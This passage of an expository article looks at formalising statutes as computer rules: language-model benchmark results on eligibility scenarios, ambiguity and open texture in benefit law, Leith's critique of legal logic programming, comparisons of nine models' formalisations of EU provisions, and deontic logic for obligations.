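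The strongest models made no mistakes on the real requirements, but the spacecraft law was harder. Crew members needed 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, but people aged 60 or over were exempt, except on orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 hours was exempt in any case. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 answered all 68 scenarios correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 correctly. Simpson and colleagues then gave Opus ten attempts at each of the seven scenarios it had failed, and all 70 answers were wrong. One common mistake was to refuse an experienced pilot who was under 60. A prompt designed to prevent such mistakes reduced the wrongful refusals from seven to four but led to 20 wrongful approvals.

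By April, Opus 4.6 scored 67 under the same name and with the same prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had dropped from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4 had stopped making its two errors on the insurance policy. Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. The engine and GPT-5.4, on a setting that made it reason before answering, got them all right. Three other configurations missed one or two. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are dated. The changes between March and April are more relevant to a benefits office, which would need the same facts to give the same answer every month.

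The engine's perfect score on the 225 scenarios is little evidence of its accuracy, because its own rules determined which answers counted as correct. Some outside evidence comes from 949 cases in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, on which the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three models. However, much of its lead over GPT-5.4 came from that model's sensitivity to the format of the prompt.

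The main benchmark tests the application of finished rules to the facts of a case, which Prolog already did automatically in 1983. It does not measure the writing of the rules, which took Sadri two months. Aethis also uses language models to draft the rules, with references to the legal text, and the rules must then pass test cases set by experts. But Simpson and colleagues guarantee only that the engine applies the rules correctly, and they warn that a badly formalised rule gives "incorrect but deterministic results". A mistake like the one about "by descent" could still go undetected if none of the test cases depended on it.

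## Handling vague terms, rival readings and obligations

A program can apply its rules correctly and still give an answer that a court would reject because the court reads the statute differently. Sergot's survey allows for this by requiring a formalisation to contain only "some chosen unambiguous interpretation" of the law, a phrase that Bench-Capon and Coenen quote.

Sometimes the grammar of a provision allows two readings, as in Bench-Capon and Coenen's pattern "Q or R and S". Suppose a statute grants the winter allowance to anyone who "is a pensioner or is disabled and has a low income". A rich pensioner qualifies if the income condition applies only to disabled people, but not if it applies to everybody. A drafter can leave this open in English, but a programmer has to group the conditions one way or the other. Bench-Capon and Coenen want the formalisation to show how its makers resolved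 each ambiguity, so that an expert who checks it can object.

### Ambiguity and vagueness in one pension

Sergot's 1988 paper takes an example from the Housewives' Non-Contributory Invalidity Pension. This benefit was for married women who had not paid enough National Insurance contributions and were too ill for paid work. They also had to be incapable of "a substantial amount of their normal household duties", as Bench-Capon (1994), in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, gives the condition. It has two readings:

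```
x meets the condition
    if there is a substantial amount of her duties that x cannot do

x meets the condition
    if not [x can do a substantial amount of her duties]
```

For example, a woman who can do 40% of her duties cannot do the other 60%. That is a substantial amount, so she qualifies on the first reading. But 40% is also a substantial amount, so she fails on the second. Different parts of the United Kingdom adopted different readings, so a woman's pension could depend on where she lived.

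The phrase "normal household duties" poses another problem because it is vague, with no sharp boundary. A programmer can list the few distinct readings of an ambiguous provision, but even officials who agreed on the first reading could disagree about whether gardening was a normal household duty.

The vagueness was deliberate. Bench-Capon, who had worked for the DHSS, recalls that officials drafting legislation knew they could not foresee every circumstance. They set strict conditions on matters such as age and residence, and worded others loosely so that adjudicators could reach a just decision. In this case the wording was too loose, and claimants' treatment varied greatly with the views of individual adjudicators. A Tribunal of Commissioners eventually issued a definitive interpretation. It was more generous than the policy makers had intended, so they had the legislation amended.

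### What a program can do about it

One remedy for ambiguity is to keep both formalisations and run each claim through both. A woman who can do only 5% of her duties qualifies on either reading, so the official can ignore the dispute. For the woman who can do 40%, the two answers differ, and the official knows that the claim depends on a disputed point of law. But each independent ambiguity with two readings doubles the number of versions, so six of them produce 64. The method is also little help with vague terms, which have no short list of readings.

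Another remedy is to ask the user. The program puts "x is incapable of her normal household duties" to the user as a question and works out the consequences of the answer. The Nationality Act program did this with undefined terms, most of which concerned plain matters such as dates and places of birth. With a vaguer term, the user has to make the hardest part of the decision, and two clerks may answer differently.

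Programmers can help the clerk somewhat by adding rules from case law. In his 1989 paper, Bench-Capon discusses the rule that a late claim for benefit fails unless the claimant shows "good cause" for the delay. Past decisions established that being confined to the house by sickness was good cause, unless the claimant lived with somebody who could reasonably be expected to send in the claim. Suppose the cases show that a 12-year-old can reasonably be expected to post a letter and a three-year-old cannot, and the next claimant lives with a six-year-old. No rule covers this case, and the answer may depend on the child, the distance to the post box and other things not mentioned in the legislation.

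Legal concepts have what legal theorists call open texture, meaning that nobody has fixed in advance how they apply to untried cases. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term, and H. L. A. Hart brought it into legal theory. Even precise terms can be hard to apply. Age is easy to establish from a birth certificate, but if a claimant has none, an official must decide what other evidence to accept.

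In the 1988 paper, Sergot wanted most legal computer systems to aid decisions rather than make them, because legal terms have open texture. When a case falls outside a term's settled uses, somebody has to decide whether the term applies, and the law gives that power to an adjudicator or a court. A program can find the point that needs a decision and work out what follows from each possible answer.

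Sergot also considered conditional answers. The program could report that Ada is entitled to benefit assuming her sickness was good cause, instead of asking whether it was. This helps an adviser see what Ada would have to argue. It is less useful to a clerk, who must still decide whether the assumption holds in order to pay or refuse the claim. A claim involving many vague terms may also produce a long list of assumptions.

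Bench-Capon and Sergot proposed a more ambitious remedy in another 1988 paper. Bench-Capon explains it in *Open Texture and Argumentation* with an imaginary Heating Addition for pensioners whose homes are "hard to heat". The programmers write rules for and against applying the term. One rule might count a house as hard to heat if somebody over eighty lives there, and another might deny this if the house is small and well insulated. When an 85-year-old lives in a small, well-insulated house, the program can derive both conclusions. Each derivation serves as an argument, like those two lawyers might put to a tribunal, so the contradiction is not the fault it would be in an ordinary program. The user compares the arguments and decides whether the term applies.

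Bench-Capon and Sergot had rejected several simpler ideas. A programmer could replace "hard to heat" with a precise test, such as a heating bill above a certain sum, but the courts might not accept that test. Fuzzy logic would let a house be hard to heat to some degree between 0 and 1, and a probabilistic program would estimate how likely it was to count as hard to heat. They saw no sensible way to obtain the numbers for either method, and called the apparent precision "spurious".

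A program with conflicting rules leaves the argument unresolved. Bench-Capon and Sergot hoped that programs would eventually weigh the arguments, which would require representing what makes an argument persuasive. When statutes conflict, lawyers can prefer the more specific law, the more recent law or the law from the higher authority, and these three principles would be easy to program. But the principles can conflict too, for instance when a local by-law is more specific than a national statute. Henry Prakken, who worked on such conflicts, at first always preferred the more specific law, but later accepted that people could also argue about which principle should come first.

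Other researchers ranked arguments by the values they promote. A favourite example is *Pierson v Post*, an American case in which Pierson killed a fox that Post was hunting. Most of the judges held that nobody owns a wild animal before seizing it, because a looser rule would be too unclear to apply. A dissenting judge wanted to encourage fox hunting, which he thought socially useful. A program can work out which side wins once it has a ranking of clarity and social usefulness. It can take that ranking from the court's decision, but it is then following a precedent that a later court may have reasons not to follow.

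### Leith's objection to rules

The remedies so far assume that much of the law is clear and that the doubtful parts can be isolated. Philip Leith denied this in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), where he attacked the work at Imperial College and argued that clear legal rules are a fiction. In the spring of 1987, *The Guardian* discussed the criticism and Kowalski replied.

In his retrospective *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith blames Hart's theory, which holds that most law is well agreed and doubt is confined to the edges. Leith calls law "agonistic", meaning that lawyers develop a position by confronting an opposing one. His evidence comes from research he did with John Morison on barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of substantive law. One barrister said that the judge made a difference in all but very few cases, and that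 with certain judges the outcome was virtually predictable. Leith finds it ludicrous to imagine two lawyers in court, each waving a printout showing that their own side wins.

Leith also complains that the Imperial group misunderstood logic, since logicians dispute whether the arrow in formal logic really means "if … then". This is the weaker part of his attack, because a logic program needs "if" to mean only that the conclusion can be drawn once the conditions hold. The Nationality Act program could use "if" in that sense without settling what it means in English.

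Sergot's position already allowed for part of the objection. A program can contain one chosen interpretation without everybody accepting it, and a program that aids decisions leaves the contested ones to people. But he had sounded more confident in 1982, when he wrote that law had "long seemed suitable for logical analysis". According to Leith, in a portrait of Kowalski published in 2002, Sergot rejected most or all of the criticisms without honestly describing how interest in logic programming had since collapsed.

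Bench-Capon's fullest answer is to Robert Moles, a colleague of Leith's in Belfast, who argued that law is not rules. In his 1994 paper, Bench-Capon shows that rules can represent even wide discretion. In simplified form:

```
x gets the benefit
    if judge j is deciding the claim of x
    and x is over 65
    and x lives in the United Kingdom
    and x seems deserving to j
```

Only the judge can answer the last question, and an adviser using the program can only predict the answer. The other conditions also depend on the judge to some extent. A judge determined to help a claimant of 55 might hold that poor health and a hard life should count as being over 65. Bench-Capon therefore interprets the rules as identifying the issues the judge must decide.

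Rules drawn from past cases need more care. If judges have always found widows deserving, a programmer can add a rule that widows are deserving, but no judge has to follow it. The program must show users that this rule is a generalisation from cases and that the age limit comes from the statute. Bench-Capon thinks the criticism applies only to "naive rule based systems, used naively", though he concedes that it may be a fair criticism of the original Nationality Act program.

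Leith and Bench-Capon were looking at different parts of the legal system. People mostly hire barristers when they disagree, so barristers see many disputes and few of the claims that a clerk settles quickly. Their experience is poor evidence that the age limit for a pension is unclear, but good evidence that a program containing one side's interpretation will not decide a contested case and that courtroom lawyers had little use for such a program. Leith is also right that a rule can look clear in print while officials apply it in different ways, as happened with the invalidity pension. Programming one reading might have made decisions more uniform, but it would not have shown which reading was right.

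### Nine formalisations of the same law

Language models can now produce many formalisations, and researchers can compare the interpretations in them. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) used nine models to formalise ten provisions of European Union law, on subjects such as data protection, unfair contract terms and prohibited uses of AI. Each model turned each provision into a tree of yes-or-no conditions leading to one conclusion, such as that a contract term is unfair.

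The nine trees for a provision used different words and divided its concepts differently, so Vernie and Grabmair had one of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, match the conditions that meant the same thing. For each pair of trees, a logic solver then searched for every combination of facts on which the two trees gave different answers. Claude Opus 4.6 turned some of these combinations into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

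The 90 formalisations made 360 pairs, of which 304 had enough matching conditions to compare usefully. In about half of the 304, the two formalisations disagreed on at least one combination of facts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other model in 71% of its pairs and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 in 32%, but a model that often disagrees with the rest may still be right. Trees that shared more of their structure did not have noticeably fewer points of disagreement, so a reviewer could not assume that two formalisations agreed because they looked alike.

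In one of the stories, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits such systems, with an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. The system is prohibited under four models' formalisations but allowed under four others, which make law enforcement a separate exception, whether or not the police acquired the data lawfully. The European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree about how the exception works. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the invalidity pension, and an official with only one of the eight formalisations would have had no sign of it.

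Other disagreements were plain mistakes. An EU directive protects consumers against unfair terms they had no chance to negotiate. A business that says it did negotiate a term has to prove it. The model Kimi K2.5 turned this rule of proof into an extra condition, so its formalisation wrongly cleared a gym's contract term limiting liability for injuries. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but they can't remove the disagreement over the police system, because lawyers have not settled the point.

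The method makes it more practical to keep several formalisations, since a lawyer can look at the cases on which they differ instead of reading every formalisation. But it cannot find an error that every formalisation shares. Kimi and another model, GLM-5.1, disagreed about the gym, yet both had wrongly treated one way of showing that a term was not negotiated as the only way. Some of the disagreement may arise because Vernie and Grabmair gave the models only the text of each provision, without the guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult.

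### Obligations and their breach

Statutes often use words such as "must", "shall" and "may". Richard Susskind wrote in 1987 that a legal program's need for deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, "would seem beyond dispute". Sergot disagreed in a 1988 paper. He proposed treating a provision that a person "shall be entitled" to a pension as a definition of who is entitled, although it may sound like an order. A program can then work out whether someone meets the definition without reasoning about what anybody ought to do.

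Bench-Capon defended this view in 1989, pointing out that working systems, including Susskind's own, did without deontic logic. He accepts that legal necessity differs from physical necessity, since a parent who must register a birth may still fail to do so, while an unsupported stone always falls. But a clerk deciding a routine claim has no power to change the law or depart from it, so for the clerk's purposes, what the law requires can be treated as what happens. A higher court does need to reason about what ought to be the case, because it may have to choose between conflicting principles and create a new rule.

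This argument covers the clerk's own conduct, but an official may also have to deal with other people who break rules. In *Deontic logic in the representation of law*, Jones and Sergot (1992) complain that many researchers misunderstood deontic logic and paid too much attention to the surface wording of statutes. So a "shall" in the text does not settle whether a program needs deontic logic. In a revised version, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995), they argue that deontic logic is needed as soon as somebody has to distinguish explicitly between what ought to be the case and what is the case. Their example, the library regulations at Imperial College, became well known in the field, and van Kralingen (1999) later used an extended version of it to demonstrate a method for building legal systems.

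Consider a simple library rule: borrowers must return a book by its due date, and anyone who is late must pay a fine. A programmer who treats the requirement as a fact might write:

```
x returns book b by date d
    if x has borrowed b
    and b is due back on d
```

If Ada's book was due yesterday and is still on her desk, the program nevertheless concludes that she has returned it. A programmer could avoid this by writing a rule only for the fine:

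```
x owes a fine for book b
    if x has borrowed b
    and b was due back on date d
    and not [x returned b by d]
```

This gives the right sum for the library to charge, but it leaves out the duty to return the book. The same rule would fit a shop that hires out books and charges for extra days. The program cannot determine whether Ada may keep the book as long as she pays, because it does not represent a late return as a breach.

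A programmer could add another concept, "x has broken the loan rule", and that may be enough for one regulation. Deontic logic offers a general treatment. It writes "it ought to be that A" as O(A) and defines "A is permitted" as "not O(not A)". A does not follow from O(A), so the program can record both that Ada ought to have returned the book and that she has not, which together make a breach.

The same distinction matters in benefit law. A definition of entitlement is enough for a program to establish that Ada is entitled to a pension. If the department then fails to pay, the representation must include both its duty to pay and the fact that no payment arrived. Jones and Sergot extend the point to the specification of computer systems. A library database designed on the assumption that borrowers always obey the rules could not record an overdue book.

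Deontic logic has difficulties of its own, and fines are among them. Suppose the library's rules and Ada's conduct give four statements:

1. O(Ada returns the book on time)
2. O(if Ada returns the book on time, she does not pay a fine)
3. If Ada does not return the book on time, O(she pays a fine)
4. Ada does not return the book on time.

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that Ada ought not to pay a fine, and the last two imply that she ought to. This logic does not allow conflicting obligations, so the four statements contradict each other, even though each is reasonable. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, and logicians have proposed many solutions. Jones and Sergot ask only that researchers take deontic logic seriously "in some form or other", and leave open which system to use for cases like Ada's.
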